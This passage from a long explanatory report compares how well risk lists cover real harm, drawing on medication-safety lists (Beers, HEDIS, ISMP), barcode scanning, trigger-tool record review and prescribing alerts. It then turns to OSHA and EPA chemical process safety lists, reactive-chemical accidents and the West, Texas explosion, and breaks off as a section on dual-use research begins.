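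The lists don't identify the drugs most likely to cause an emergency admission because they were written for a different purpose. A drug belongs on the Beers list if most older patients would do better without it or with something else. A patient who takes diphenhydramine to sleep can usually try another remedy, but one who takes warfarin for an irregular heartbeat may have a stroke without it, and in 2011 there was little else to offer.

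The American Geriatrics Society (AGS) has since made this purpose more explicit by publishing a companion list of substitutes, which it announced in July 2025 in *AGS Releases New Beers Criteria® Alternatives List to Support Safer Prescribing*. According to *Alternative Treatments to Selected Medications in the 2023 American Geriatrics Society Beers* (2025), the list includes both drugs and non-drug treatments, which are often safer and at least as effective.

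When a necessary drug causes harm, its use needs to be managed better. Budnitz and colleagues point to specialised services that monitor patients on warfarin, which reduce bleeding and clots. If doctors had stopped prescribing every Beers drug, and the replacements had caused no harm, there would have been at most 6,607 fewer admissions a year. Cutting warfarin admissions by a fifth would have prevented about as many (6,634). Cutting them by less than 4% would have matched the complete removal of HEDIS drugs.

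The lists are still useful. Stopping a drug that does a patient little good is worthwhile even if it prevents few admissions, and an insurer can count prescriptions much more easily than it can judge whether a doctor is managing warfarin well. But a low count of "high-risk" prescriptions does not show that older patients are safe from their drugs, although the name of the HEDIS measure makes it easy to think so.

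### The same admissions under ISMP's list

Warfarin and insulin are both on ISMP's hospital list. A list of just those two drugs would have covered up to 47% of the admissions, about seven times as many as the entire Beers criteria. ISMP's president, Mike Cohen, told Drug Topics that most of the leading drugs were already on ISMP's list for care outside hospitals, and described the findings as "great support for the concept of high-alert drugs".

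Cohen has a point, since over 95% of the warfarin and insulin admissions were overdoses under Budnitz and colleagues' broad definition. But having a second nurse check insulin on a ward doesn't protect someone who injects it at home and then skips lunch. Cohen suggested better education for patients and their caregivers.

### Harm that emergency doctors may miss

The coverage figures also depend on which harms the hospitals recorded. On the geriatrics blog GeriPal, Eric Widera objected that the study counted a case only if an emergency doctor recognised and recorded the drug's role. Emergency doctors are good at spotting a haemorrhage in someone on warfarin, and a quick blood test will reveal low blood sugar. They are probably much worse at recognising that a sleeping pill has made an 85-year-old confused, because infections, dementia and many other things also cause confusion. Ward staff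 may identify the drug days later, if anyone does.

This is a serious objection, because confusion and falls are among the main reasons sedatives and older antihistamines are on the Beers list. Budnitz and colleagues acknowledge that their method favours sudden, well-known effects and those an emergency department can test for. Emergency doctors did catch some other effects, though nobody knows how many they missed. Altered mental status accounted for 42% of the admissions from drugs that act on the brain, and falls or other injuries for 15%.

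Suppose they recognised only one in five of the admissions that Beers drugs caused, but every admission that other drugs caused. The Beers share would then be about 26% instead of 6.6%. On the same assumption about HEDIS drugs, their share would rise from 1.2% to about 6%. Widera's objection could therefore mean that the published percentages are far too low, but listed drugs would account for most of the admissions only if the failure to recognise them were extreme.

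Harm that never leads to an emergency visit is harder to account for. The 2023 Beers criteria warn that long exposure to drugs such as diphenhydramine is associated with dementia. If that association is causal, the damage builds up over years, and emergency doctors won't record it as a drug reaction.

Studies can also underestimate the harm of a listed drug when they look at people who already take it. *Polypharmacy Management in the Older Adults* cites two large European studies that found no association between Beers drugs and adverse reactions. Such results can be misleading if most participants have taken the drug for a long time. Someone whom a sedative made unsteady in the first week has probably stopped taking it, leaving those who tolerate it. The drug then looks safer than it would be for a new patient.

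This criticism applies less to Budnitz's count of admissions, which includes early reactions if the patient reached hospital and a doctor recognised the cause. The rates per visit are more open to it, because patients who have taken a drug for years without trouble keep adding visits to the denominator. This could be true of warfarin as well as Beers drugs, so it is unclear how much it changes the comparison between them.

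### The 2014 action plan and later figures

In 2014 the US Department of Health and Human Services published its National Action Plan for Adverse Drug Event Prevention. The plan focused on three groups of drugs that cause a lot of serious, preventable harm: anticoagulants (blood thinners such as warfarin), diabetes drugs and opioid painkillers.

In national surveillance for 2013 and 2014, again based on 58 emergency departments, the plan's three groups accounted for an estimated 59.9% of emergency visits for drug harm among people aged 65 and over. Drugs on the 2015 Beers list accounted for 3.4%, and the "always avoid" drugs for 1.8%. The 3.4% leaves out insulin and aspirin, which the criteria restricted only for certain uses.

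The plan's high coverage partly reflects how its drugs were chosen. The choice relied on data about harms that doctors already recognised and recorded, so if those data missed confusion or slow damage, the plan probably does too. The 2013–2014 figures are too early to show whether the plan worked. In those years, older adults made 9.7 emergency visits for drug harm per 1,000 people a year, up from 5.2 in 2005–2006, although better detection of harm from blood thinners may explain some of the increase.

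By 2013–2014, rivaroxaban, one of the newer blood thinners, was already the fifth most common drug in older adults' emergency visits for drug harm, at 2.9%. Warfarin still accounted for 31.9%, but patients harmed by the newer blood thinners were about as likely to need admission as those harmed by warfarin.

Warfarin had been putting tens of thousands of older people in hospital every year, but it met the panel's test for the Beers list only once doctors had something better to prescribe. The 2023 Beers criteria advise against starting most older patients on it for an irregular heartbeat (unless a faulty valve is involved) or for clots in the veins, because the newer drugs cause less major bleeding and work at least as well. They also advise against long-term rivaroxaban for these conditions, since other drugs in its class, particularly apixaban, appear safer.

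The 2023 edition also restricts sulfonylureas (a common group of oral diabetes drugs), one way of dosing insulin, and starting aspirin in people without heart disease. It therefore affects all four drug groups behind most of the admissions in 2007–2009. But most of these entries come with conditions, so the edition does not necessarily cover two thirds of the harm. For example, someone who has done well on warfarin for years may reasonably stay on it. The AAFP, an association of family doctors, adds that the criteria cannot distinguish the risks for a frail patient from those for a healthy one.

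These conditions make the criteria more sensible for a doctor treating a patient, but harder for an insurer to apply. A prescription record shows that a patient received warfarin, but often not why, or whether the doctor had considered an alternative. The panel acknowledges that such rules may not work well as quality measures. An insurer that wants a simple count may therefore include only the drugs that doctors should always avoid, which accounted for 1.8% of the visits.

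## Hospital checks that cover every drug

Hospitals also have safety practices that apply to every drug. Nurses scan barcodes to check each dose just before giving it, and reviewers later search a random sample of patients' notes for signs of harm. Scanning can therefore prevent errors with drugs missing from high-risk lists, and record review can show how much harm those drugs do.

### Scanning each dose

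Scanning depends on an electronic record of what doctors have ordered for each patient. A typical check goes like this:

1. A doctor orders a drug, and the order appears in the patient's electronic medication record.
2. At the bedside, the nurse scans a barcode on the patient's wristband.
3. The nurse scans the barcode on the drug's packaging.
4. The software compares the two scans with the order and warns the nurse if something doesn't match.
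5. If everything matches, the nurse gives the dose.

*Impact of barcode medication administration on patient safety in UK hospital settings*, the plan for a study, says the barcode system is meant to ensure the right patient, drug, dose, route and time. The patient's orders are in effect an allowlist. The system accepts a dose without a warning only if someone has ordered it for that patient, so nystatin gets the same check as morphine.

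The main controlled study is Poon and colleagues' *Effect of bar-code technology on the safety of medication administration* (2010), conducted in an American teaching hospital that was introducing scanners together with an electronic medication record. Observers watched staff give 14,041 doses on units that had the new system and units that did not yet have it. Two clinicians then judged which errors could have harmed the patient. The researchers also checked 3,082 orders for copying mistakes.

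| Type of error | Rate without the system | Rate with the system | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in giving drugs, except timing | 11.5% | 6.8% | 41.4% |
| Potentially harmful errors, except timing | 3.1% | 1.6% | 50.8% |
| Errors in copying orders | 6.1% | 0% | 100% |

Doses given too early or too late became 27.3% less common, but the rate of potentially harmful timing errors did not change significantly.

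These figures work out to one fewer error for about every 21 doses scanned, compared with one for every 1,160 double checks in the older study of one nurse versus two. Much of that gap probably comes from how the researchers counted errors, since the older study recorded only about three errors per 1,000 medications even with a single nurse. The relative reductions are closer, at 41% for scanning and 29% for double checks.

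Poon and colleagues did not assign units to the system at random, so other changes in the hospital may have contributed to the improvement. They also tested two changes at once. Copying errors presumably disappeared because nobody had to copy orders by hand any more, not because of scanning. The study measured potential harm rather than injuries.

Even so, halving the harm from all drugs would be a large effect. In the Helsinki children's department, a perfect gate on ISMP's listed drugs would have removed 42% of the reports of harm. A mediocre check on every drug could match that, though perhaps not for the worst errors, most of which involved listed drugs.

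Later research is less consistent. According to the British study plan, four systematic reviews suggest that scanning may reduce errors involving the wrong patient, drug, dose or route, but has little effect on timing. The results vary considerably between studies, perhaps because hospitals set up and use the systems differently.

Barakat and Franklin (2020), in *An Evaluation of the Impact of Barcode Patient and Medication Scanning*, compared two similar surgical wards in a British hospital, one with scanners and one without, and found no apparent difference in the length of drug rounds. Nurses confirmed the patient's identity only 74% of the time on the ward without scanners, and more often on the ward with them. The study covered only two wards, but if scanning adds little work, a hospital can use it for every drug.

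### What a scan misses

A scan only checks whether the dose matches the order. If a doctor orders ten times the right dose, the scan will approve it. Scanning also won't prevent harm from a drug that everyone used correctly, such as a bleed in a patient on a sensible dose of warfarin.

Some errors happen after the scan. In Helsinki, someone set a pump to deliver dopamine at a hundred times the intended rate. A barcode identifies the bag of dopamine, but the software doesn't receive the rate the nurse enters unless the pump is connected to the same system.

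Scanning might not stop the tranexamic acid mix-ups either. A patient having a knee replacement is often due to receive both tranexamic acid and a spinal anaesthetic, so either vial could match an order, and the scanner cannot detect whether the syringe is going into a vein or the spine. The name on the screen might still alert an anaesthetist who stopped to read it.

Staff also work around the scanner. *Conceptual Framework of the Impact of Health Technology on Healthcare System* lists torn or missing barcodes, faulty scanners and failing batteries among the problems that hinder scanning and delay doses. A nurse with a dead scanner and a patient in pain may reasonably give the drug first and update the record later. A nurse can also scan a spare copy of the patient's barcode at the desk, which is quicker but removes the check on identity. The second workaround is harder to detect because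 it leaves the same record as a proper scan.

Better equipment removes some of the temptation to skip scanning. In *Facilitators and barriers in using barcode technology to ensure safe medication dispensing*, pharmacists at a children's hospital said that having more working barcodes encouraged them to scan, and that scanning saved time, for example by replacing a manual double check by a colleague.

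### Searching records for harm

How well these measures appear to work depends on how a hospital counts its errors. According to the same paper on health technology, hospitals in the United Arab Emirates had zero dispensing errors in 2017 and 2018 after linking barcodes to an automated pharmacy. That could mean there were no errors, or that nobody found any.

Most hospitals rely on staff to report what goes wrong, but reviewers can also look for problems in patients' records. Reading every page of every patient's notes would take too long, so reviewers use triggers, which are clues that something may have gone wrong. The best-known trigger method is the Global Trigger Tool from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), an American nonprofit. It uses between 47 and 55 triggers, according to *Evaluation of Global trigger tool as a medication safety tool*.

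A hospital draws a random sample of patients who have gone home. Trained reviewers, usually nurses and pharmacists, search each record for triggers such as an abnormal blood test, a sudden order to stop a drug, or a dose of an antidote. When they find one, they look more closely to decide whether the patient was harmed and how badly. A doctor must confirm the result.

The triggers are also a list, so the method could miss harm that leaves none of these clues. But they mostly describe what happens to a patient when something goes wrong, and many different drugs can cause the same abnormal blood test, so reviewers don't need to suspect a particular drug in advance.

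Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011), in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*, compared this method with two others on the same 795 patients from three large American hospitals with well-established safety programmes. The other methods were voluntary reporting by staff and a set of government indicators that search the diagnosis codes hospitals record when patients leave. At one hospital, a team led by doctors also reviewed all the information available on each patient to estimate how many harmed patients each method had missed.

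| Method | Harmful events found | Events in the three most severe grades | Share of harmed patients identified at one hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger tool | 354 | 26 | 94.9% |
| Diagnosis codes | 35 | 5 | 5.8% |
| Voluntary reporting | 4 | 2 | 0% |
| All methods | 393 | 33 | |

Voluntary reporting found 1% of the events and missed 31 of the 33 most severe. The trigger tool also missed some events. According to the study, diagnosis codes rather than the tool identified four of the eight deaths.

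The 1% warrants caution, partly because IHI, which developed the tool, helped fund the study, and all the researchers had ties to IHI. The researchers also counted any physical harm from medical care, whether or not anyone had made a mistake. A nurse who sees a known side effect of a correctly chosen drug may not think there is anything to report.

Other estimates are higher, though still low. HHS OIG, the inspector general's office at the US health department, found in *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* that these systems captured about 14% of harm to patients on Medicare. When it later traced another 266 harmful events back to the hospitals, 49% were missing from the hospitals' systems and it was unclear whether another 16% had been captured, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*.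 In 46% of the missed cases, staff had not considered the event to be harm.

These gaps affect the coverage figure from Helsinki, which comes entirely from voluntary reports. Suppose staff there reported 10% of the harm from listed drugs but only 5% of the harm from other drugs. The true numbers would then be 1,660 and 4,660 harmful events, and the list's coverage would be 26% instead of 42%. If staff instead reported a larger share of the harm from other drugs than from listed drugs, the true coverage would be higher than 42%.

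*The Safety of Inpatient Health Care* (Bates and colleagues, 2023) reports on 2,809 randomly chosen admissions to 11 Massachusetts hospitals in 2018. Nurses searched the records, and doctors judged the cases they flagged. At least one harmful event occurred in 23.6% of admissions. Drugs caused 39% of the 978 events, more than any other category. The doctors judged 222 of the 978 events preventable. About a third of the events were serious or worse, but only 1% of admissions involved one that was both serious and preventable.

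Doctors do not always agree on such judgments. *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool* cites a review of the IHI tool in which reviewers agreed 83% to 94% of the time. Record review will also miss harm that staff did not write down.

### Why a list cannot measure its own coverage

A hospital that investigates harm only when it involves a listed drug might find 20 cases a year. The list would cover 80% of the harm if unlisted drugs caused five more cases, but 10% if they caused 180 more. The hospital's files would look the same either way, and a manager who calculated coverage from them would get 100%.

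To find out which situation it is in, the hospital has to look for harm without using the list, then check which cases the list would have included. HHS OIG did this in *Adverse Events in Hospitals* (2022) for two lists that Medicare uses to reduce payments to hospitals. The lists name conditions that patients acquire in hospital, not drugs, but the principle is the same. Reviewers examined the records of 770 randomly chosen Medicare patients and found that a quarter had suffered harm. Only 5% of the harmful events were on one list and 2% on the other.

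The reviewers judged only 43% of the events preventable, and it would make little sense for Medicare to penalise hospitals for the rest. But even if every event on the longer list was preventable, the list would have covered only about 12% of the preventable harm. HHS OIG recommended broadening both lists.

Official reports alone would have given regulators little idea of the scale of the harm. Of the 266 events that HHS OIG traced, hospitals had captured 94. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that rules required hospitals to report only 15 of those 94 to Medicare or state authorities, and that they had reported five.

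A hospital that already reviews records could measure its high-alert list's coverage by adding one question to the form about whether the drug that caused the harm was on the list. Bates and colleagues found roughly 380 harmful events caused by drugs, which would be enough to estimate a list's coverage to within about five percentage points, ignoring that some patients had several events. An estimate for preventable harm alone would be much less precise.

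### When an audit finds nothing

A smaller organisation might instead check a few hundred unlisted actions and find no harm. This is good news, but unlisted actions could still cause harm too rarely to show up in a sample of that size.

If the true rate of harm is p, the chance of finding none in n randomly chosen actions is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean audit is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

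(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, the solution is very close to p = 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 300 clean reviews, the upper 95% bound on the rate of harm is about 3/300, or 1%.

The invented organisation from the first section carries out 9,500 unlisted actions a year, so a rate of 1% would mean 95 harmful events, compared with 20 from listed actions. In a hospital that gives a million unlisted doses a year, the same rate would mean 10,000 harmful events. The true rate may be far lower, but the audit can't show that.

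To show that unlisted actions cause less harm than listed ones, the organisation would need an upper bound below 20 in 9,500. By the same rule, that takes about 1,400 reviews with no harmful events, nearly three times the number done at the gate.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewers recognise every case of harm. If they recognise only half, the upper bound after 300 clean reviews doubles to 2%. An audit that relied on voluntary reporting would be very weak evidence of safety, even if it found no harm.

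### Alerts on every prescription

Checking every drug is most burdensome when each check interrupts a person. Prescribing software compares new orders with information such as the patient's allergies, other drugs and kidney function, and alerts the doctor to possible problems. It can cover every drug in the hospital, but it produces many alerts.

*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* counted 4.4 million alerts for 5.1 million prescriptions at two Saudi hospitals. Inpatients had more than three alerts for each drug ordered. Staff overrode 95% of the alerts and gave no reason for more than a third of them.

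Many alerts should be overridden, such as one about a drug the patient has taken safely for years, so a high override rate does not prove that doctors are careless. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies with override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. Reviewers in those studies judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. The share depended heavily on the type of alert. For allergy alerts, at least 63% of overrides were appropriate in every study that reported a figure, while for drug interaction alerts the share ranged from 0% to 95%.

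*Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients*, a German-language review, estimates that intensive care staff override about 90% of interaction alerts and that 84% of those overrides seem appropriate. Out of 100 alerts, staff would rightly override about 76, wrongly override 14 and accept 10. If all 10 accepted alerts were worth heeding, staff would have overridden 14 of the 24 that mattered, and patients would have received the drugs despite the software's warnings.

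Some evidence suggests that the number of alerts is part of the problem. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a study in British hospitals in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported a greater loss of vigilance, and overrode more alerts, than those who received fewer than ten. This fits the assumption in Turan's simulation that reviewers tire. But the nurses partly assessed themselves, and those with more alerts may have had busier shifts.

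One remedy is to show fewer alerts. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* studied American primary care practices that had already screened out many unimportant interaction alerts, and doctors accepted 40% of the rest. That is four times the rate implied by the intensive care figures, although the settings are very different. But in a sample from the 62 doctors and other prescribers who overrode alerts most often, about a third of the overrides were inappropriate, and some exposed patients to dangerous falls in blood pressure.

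The best test so far is a trial of 9,887 patients in nine Dutch intensive care units. The units switched in random order to a system that showed alerts only for high-risk drug combinations. The German-language review reports that staff gave 12% to 14% fewer high-risk combinations after the change, and that patients spent less time in intensive care. The result does not isolate the benefit of narrowing the alerts, because four of the nine units had no interaction alerts before the trial.

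To reduce the number of alerts, the Dutch researchers drew up another high-risk list, this one of combinations for which alerts should still be shown. The software can still check every prescription against its full set of rules and record the warnings it doesn't show. A hospital could review a random sample of those hidden warnings to find out what its shorter list was missing, without interrupting doctors.

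## Reactive chemicals and the US process safety list

The Dutch researchers listed combinations of drugs because two drugs that are fairly safe on their own can be dangerous together. The same is true of industrial chemicals, but the main US list for preventing chemical disasters at work includes only individual substances.

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued the list in 1992 as part of its Process Safety Management standard. One reason for the standard was the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, which killed about 2,000 people within a short time. The current text, in eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, applies to any process that involves a listed chemical at or above a set quantity. J. J. Keller's *Appendix A to §1910.119* (2026) gives this quantity as 150 pounds (68 kg) for acrolein and 2,500 pounds (about 1.1 tonnes) for acetaldehyde.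 The standard also covers flammable liquids and gases as a class, once a site holds 10,000 pounds in one place, so they don't have to be listed individually.

A company that reaches the threshold takes on 14 sets of duties. OSHA's *Process Safety Management* lists training, equipment maintenance, permits for welding and other hot work, and emergency planning among them. The most important duty here is the process hazard analysis, an organised study of what could go wrong and which safeguards the process needs. A company that holds only unlisted, non-flammable chemicals can skip all 14, although other safety rules may apply.

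### How OSHA chose the reactive chemicals

A reactive hazard exists where a chemical change could release heat, energy or gas faster than the surroundings can safely absorb it. OSHA's list has 131 distinct chemicals, and 38 of them have high ratings for reactive hazard. The Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but does not write regulations, describes how these 38 were chosen in *Improving Reactive Hazard Management* (2002). OSHA took them from a 1975 National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) table that rates the instability of chemicals from 0 to 4, and chose those rated 3 or 4.

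NFPA designed the ratings to help emergency crews. The ratings describe how unstable a substance is by itself in storage and do not cover its reactions with other substances, except water. They are based partly on judgment. The table covered only 325 chemicals, while more than 200,000 appear in national and international regulations. NFPA told the Board that the ratings were not a sufficient basis for a regulatory list.

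The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a parallel rule, the Risk Management Program of 1996, which protects the public around a plant. EPA chose the chemicals it covers for toxicity and flammability. It listed none for reactivity because it could not find a property of individual substances that would identify the dangerously reactive ones.

### The 2002 investigation

The Chemical Safety Board began its study after a 1998 accident at a dye plant in New Jersey. Its *Justification 2003* describes how two relatively stable materials reacted violently together, ruptured a reactor and injured nine workers. Some people wanted new regulation immediately, while others thought the existing rules were good enough.

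To find out how common such accidents were, the Chemical Safety Board searched more than 40 sources, including government databases, technical literature and news reports. It found 167 serious incidents in the United States between January 1980 and June 2001. Forty-eight of them killed a total of 108 people. More than half of the 167 involved chemicals not covered by the existing OSHA and EPA process safety rules.

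OSHA's standard alone covered the chemicals in 30% of incidents and did not cover them in 50%. The Board could not tell in the remaining 20%, so coverage was between 30% and 50%. For EPA's programme, it was between 20% and 40%. These ranges may be too high, because the Board often did not know whether a plant held enough of a chemical to reach the threshold. The Board also counted incidents from before the rules existed, so the figures show what the lists would have covered rather than how well they worked.

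The NFPA ratings did worse:

| NFPA rating | Meaning | Share of the 167 incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Can readily explode at normal temperature and pressure | 3% |
| 3 | Can explode, but needs a strong trigger or heating in a confined space | 8% |
| 2 | Readily undergoes violent change at high temperature and pressure | 20% |
| 1 | Normally stable, but can become unstable at high temperature and pressure | 11% |
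| 0 | Normally stable, even in a fire | 21% |
| Not rated | | 36% |

Only about a tenth of the incidents involved chemicals rated 3 or 4, the ratings that OSHA used. Most of the incidents that its standard covered must therefore have involved chemicals that it covered for another reason, such as toxicity or flammability. A tenth is still a lot for such a small group of chemicals, so the highly rated ones probably were unusually dangerous. But nearly 60% of the incidents involved chemicals with a rating of 0 or no rating.

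These percentages count incidents, not deaths. Twelve accidents caused 67 of the 108 deaths, and one explosion in Channelview, Texas, killed 17 people. Coverage weighted by deaths would depend heavily on which chemicals happened to be involved in those few accidents.

The Board also warned that its 167 incidents were a sample too incomplete to show rates or trends. EPA had received reports of only a quarter of the sampled incidents that occurred between June 1994 and June 1999. EPA's accident reports covered a limited group of chemicals, none of them chosen for reactivity. Like a hospital that investigates only incidents involving high-alert drugs, EPA could not have used those reports to learn how much harm its list left out.

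### What a list of single substances leaves out

In June 1999 a truck driver arrived at Whitehall Leather in Michigan during the night shift with a load of sodium hydrosulfide solution. The shift supervisor had previously received only ferrous sulfate on that shift, which everyone on site called "pickle acid." The supervisor assumed this delivery was the same and sent the driver to the pickle acid tank. The two chemicals reacted to produce hydrogen sulfide, a poisonous gas, which killed the driver and injured an employee.

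NFPA had rated neither chemical, and neither was on OSHA's list. Listing both might have led the company to study the danger, but the danger came from putting one into the other. A list could cover pairs instead, but n chemicals form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 52,650 for the 325 chemicals in NFPA's table and about 20 billion for 200,000 chemicals. Some accidents also happen only when a third substance is present, such as a contaminant that speeds up the reaction.

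The danger of a reactive chemical also depends on its temperature, concentration and quantity. At a warehouse in Arkansas in 1997, workers put sacks of a pesticide too close to a hot pipe. The pesticide broke down and gave off flammable vapour, and the explosion killed three firefighters. In Pennsylvania in 1999, Concept Sciences was making a 50% hydroxylamine solution, but the last recorded concentration in one tank was 86%. Hydroxylamine can explode at about 85%, and the explosion of this batch killed five people. A larger batch can be more dangerous because it has less surface for its volume and so loses heat more slowly. Doubling every dimension of a tank gives it eight times the volume but only four times the surface.

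Hydroxylamine was on OSHA's list, with a rating of 3. Concept Sciences knew that it could explode but had not properly evaluated the danger in its own process. Listing a chemical can require a company to do a hazard analysis, but it doesn't ensure that the analysis is adequate.

The Chemical Safety Board attributed 36% of the 167 incidents to contact between incompatible chemicals and 35% to runaway reactions, which produce heat faster than it can escape. Only a quarter of the incidents involved reactor vessels, where companies carry out reactions on purpose. More than 90% involved hazards already described in the published literature.

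So the knowledge usually existed, and a plant is much better placed to use it than a national regulator. A plant with 30 chemicals has only 435 pairs to consider, and its engineers know the temperatures and quantities. They can draw up an interaction matrix, a table of which chemicals must not be mixed. Seven of the nine companies in the Board's survey used one. A matrix alone would not have prevented the mix-up at Whitehall, because that also required a reliable way to identify each delivery. Nearly half of the 37 incidents with any information about causes involved poor procedures for storing or handling chemicals.

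### The explosion at West, Texas

On April 17, 2013, a fire broke out at the West Fertilizer Company, which supplied farms around the town of West, and the ammonium nitrate fertiliser stored there exploded. The blast killed 12 emergency responders and three members of the public and injured more than 260 people, according to the Chemical Safety Board's *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion* (2016). Most of the dead were volunteer firefighters. Occupational Health & Safety's *West Report Calls for OSHA, EPA Regulatory Changes* (2016) quotes the lead investigator's finding that training materials had not adequately warned responders that this fertiliser could detonate in a fire.

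Its legal status in 2013 varied from rule to rule:

| Federal rule | Ammonium nitrate at West |
|---|---|
| OSHA's process safety standard | Not on the list |
| EPA's Risk Management Program | Not on the list, although the programme covered the site's ammonia tanks |
| OSHA's standard on explosives and blasting agents | Covered by a section on storage |
| Federal right-to-know law on hazardous chemicals | Subject to confusion over an exemption for agriculture |

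The storage section was the only OSHA rule in the table that clearly applied, but it seems to have had little effect. DTN Progressive Farmer's *OSHA Shortfalls Seen in West, Texas* (2016) reports that the Board found no evidence that OSHA had cited the company under it before the explosion. Even in 2014, the fertiliser industry acknowledged that staff had little awareness that the section applied to ammonium nitrate. The section is in a standard on explosives, where someone who sells fertiliser might not think to look.

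OSHA appears to have left ammonium nitrate off its process safety list by mistake. Safety News Alert's *Multiple failures, including by regulators, led to explosion that claimed 15 lives* cites the Chemical Safety Board's finding that the chemical's reactive properties would have qualified it for inclusion. In 2001, OSHA shelved a late-1990s proposal to add ammonium nitrate and other highly reactive chemicals, according to the Board's *West Preliminary Findings*. The Board's study the following year included a 1994 explosion at an ammonium nitrate plant in Port Neal, Iowa, that killed four people.

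Unlike the accident at Whitehall, this one partly reflected a flaw in the list, which omitted a substance that met its own criteria. Adding one name would have corrected that. But the surroundings also made the fertiliser more dangerous. During the fire, soot, molten asphalt and molten plastic from an overhead conveyor contaminated it and produced an explosive mixture. A proper hazard analysis might have identified the risk of storing it among materials that could burn or melt.

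The ammonia tanks, which EPA's programme covered, withstood the blast. Texas Farm Bureau's *Federal report released on West Fertilizer explosion* quotes the Board's finding that employees and emergency responders were more aware of the ammonia's hazards. Regulation may explain some of that difference, but ammonia is also a toxic gas with a strong smell, so people would probably be wary of it even if it were not listed.

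### Proposed remedies and the objections

The simplest remedy is to lengthen the list. In April 1995, water got into a blender of aluminium powder and sodium hydrosulfite at Napp Technologies in New Jersey, and the resulting explosion and fire killed five workers. NFPA rated the two ingredients only 1 and 2, so neither was on OSHA's list, although a safety sheet for the finished mixture rated it 3. Six labour unions then asked OSHA to add all chemicals rated 1 or 2.

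Two industry groups, the Chemical Manufacturers Association and the American Petroleum Institute, replied that this would greatly increase costs, especially for small businesses, without much benefit. The Board's later figures partly support them, since chemicals rated 1 to 4 accounted for only 42% of the incidents. But that is about four times the share from chemicals rated 3 or 4.

A second approach defines a group of chemicals by a measurable property, as OSHA does for flammable liquids. In 2002 New Jersey was considering a rule for processes with a reactive hazard that could release 100 calories of heat per gram. The rule would apply above a quantity large enough to produce a set blast pressure 100 metres away, and a plant could be exempted by showing that no such explosion was possible. The rule would cover mixtures as well as single substances. It would do less to prevent accidents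 like the one at Whitehall, where nobody planned to mix the chemicals and the danger was poisonous gas rather than a blast. Toxic gas releases without a fire or explosion made up 37% of the incidents.

EPA objected to listing groups of substances because it read the Clean Air Act as requiring a list of individual ones. It also said it had found no technically sound way to decide which substances were reactive. The Chemical Safety Board advised the agency to ask Congress for more authority if necessary.

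The Board also considered making plants evaluate their own processes first. The hazard analysis would then determine which processes OSHA's standard covered, whereas now the list determines which plants must do the analysis. This approach could account for mixtures, temperatures and quantities, but it requires expertise at the plant and among the regulators who check the work. Someone must also decide which plants have to do the evaluation. One option was to select them by industry, but about 30% of the incidents happened outside chemical manufacturing, so that could leave out many of the places where people mix chemicals by accident.

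Federal law already requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious injury, and EPA enforces a similar general duty. Like the general ban in the chemical weapons treaty, these duties can apply to dangers that are on no list. In practice, OSHA has to show that the employer or its industry recognised the hazard and that a feasible remedy existed. In 2001 it told the Board that it knew of no industry standard on managing reactive hazards that it could use as evidence. EPA had issued an order under its own duty only once for a reactive hazard. A general duty also gives small companies little help in working out which of their chemicals to worry about.

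After the explosion in West, Texas, the Chemical Safety Board recommended that EPA add ammonium nitrate to its risk management programme. It recommended that OSHA either add the chemical to the process safety standard or clarify its explosives standard. It also wanted existing sites to gradually replace wooden storage bins with non-combustible ones.

The Agricultural Retailers Association objected to both listings. The Texas Farm Bureau reports that the association put the cost of applying OSHA's process safety standard to fertiliser retailers at more than $100 million. In Feedstuffs' *West Fertilizer explosion scrutinized*, the association argued that the standard is for manufacturers, and that EPA's programme mainly covers releases into the air, whereas ammonium nitrate is a dry solid. It preferred to update the existing storage section, which is reasonable and close to one of the two options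 the Board gave OSHA. Its point about air releases is a weaker safety argument, because a solid can also explode and kill people nearby.

### The federal rules in 2026

Neither agency has put ammonium nitrate on its list. OSHA was revising the process safety standard, but by late 2024 it had moved the project from a proposed rule back to an earlier stage, according to Safety+Health's *Trump administration publishes its latest regulatory agenda*. It later moved the project to its "long-term actions", where it remained in July 2026, according to J. J. Keller's *OSHA publishes long-awaited Regulatory Agenda* (2026). OSHA expects to take no new regulatory action on such items within 12 months, according to Orr & Reno's *OSHA Regulatory Agenda 2026*.

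EPA told the Board in February 2023 that it intended to evaluate adding ammonium nitrate in a future action, so the Board kept its recommendation open (Chemical Safety Board, *Status Change Summary*, 2023). EPA's 2024 revision of the programme tightened requirements but still left the chemical out. About 1,300 sites nationwide store it, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *A new EPA rule is meant to prevent chemical disasters*.

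In February 2026 EPA proposed to relax the 2024 requirements. Its *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule* (2026) says the aims are to avoid duplication and to remove burdens where no specific data show that the rule reduces accidents. The proposal would change several duties due to begin in May 2027 and realign the programme with OSHA's standard, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *RMP Rulemaking Redux*. In 2002 the Board had also asked for the two rules to be more compatible, but it wanted both agencies to extend them to reactive hazards.

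## Government lists of dual-use research and chemicals

OSHA and EPA wrote their lists to prevent accidents. Governments also try to stop people from turning germs and chemicals into weapons. This is difficult because much of the relevant work is dual-use, meaning it can serve both peaceful and harmful ends. A study of how a virus evades a vaccine could help someone improve the vaccine or defeat it. AI developers who screen text with keyword filters have the same problem.

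A 2012 US policy required review only when research matched a short list. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, instead bans any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon. Its lists mainly determine what countries must declare and what inspectors visit.

### The two-part test of 2012

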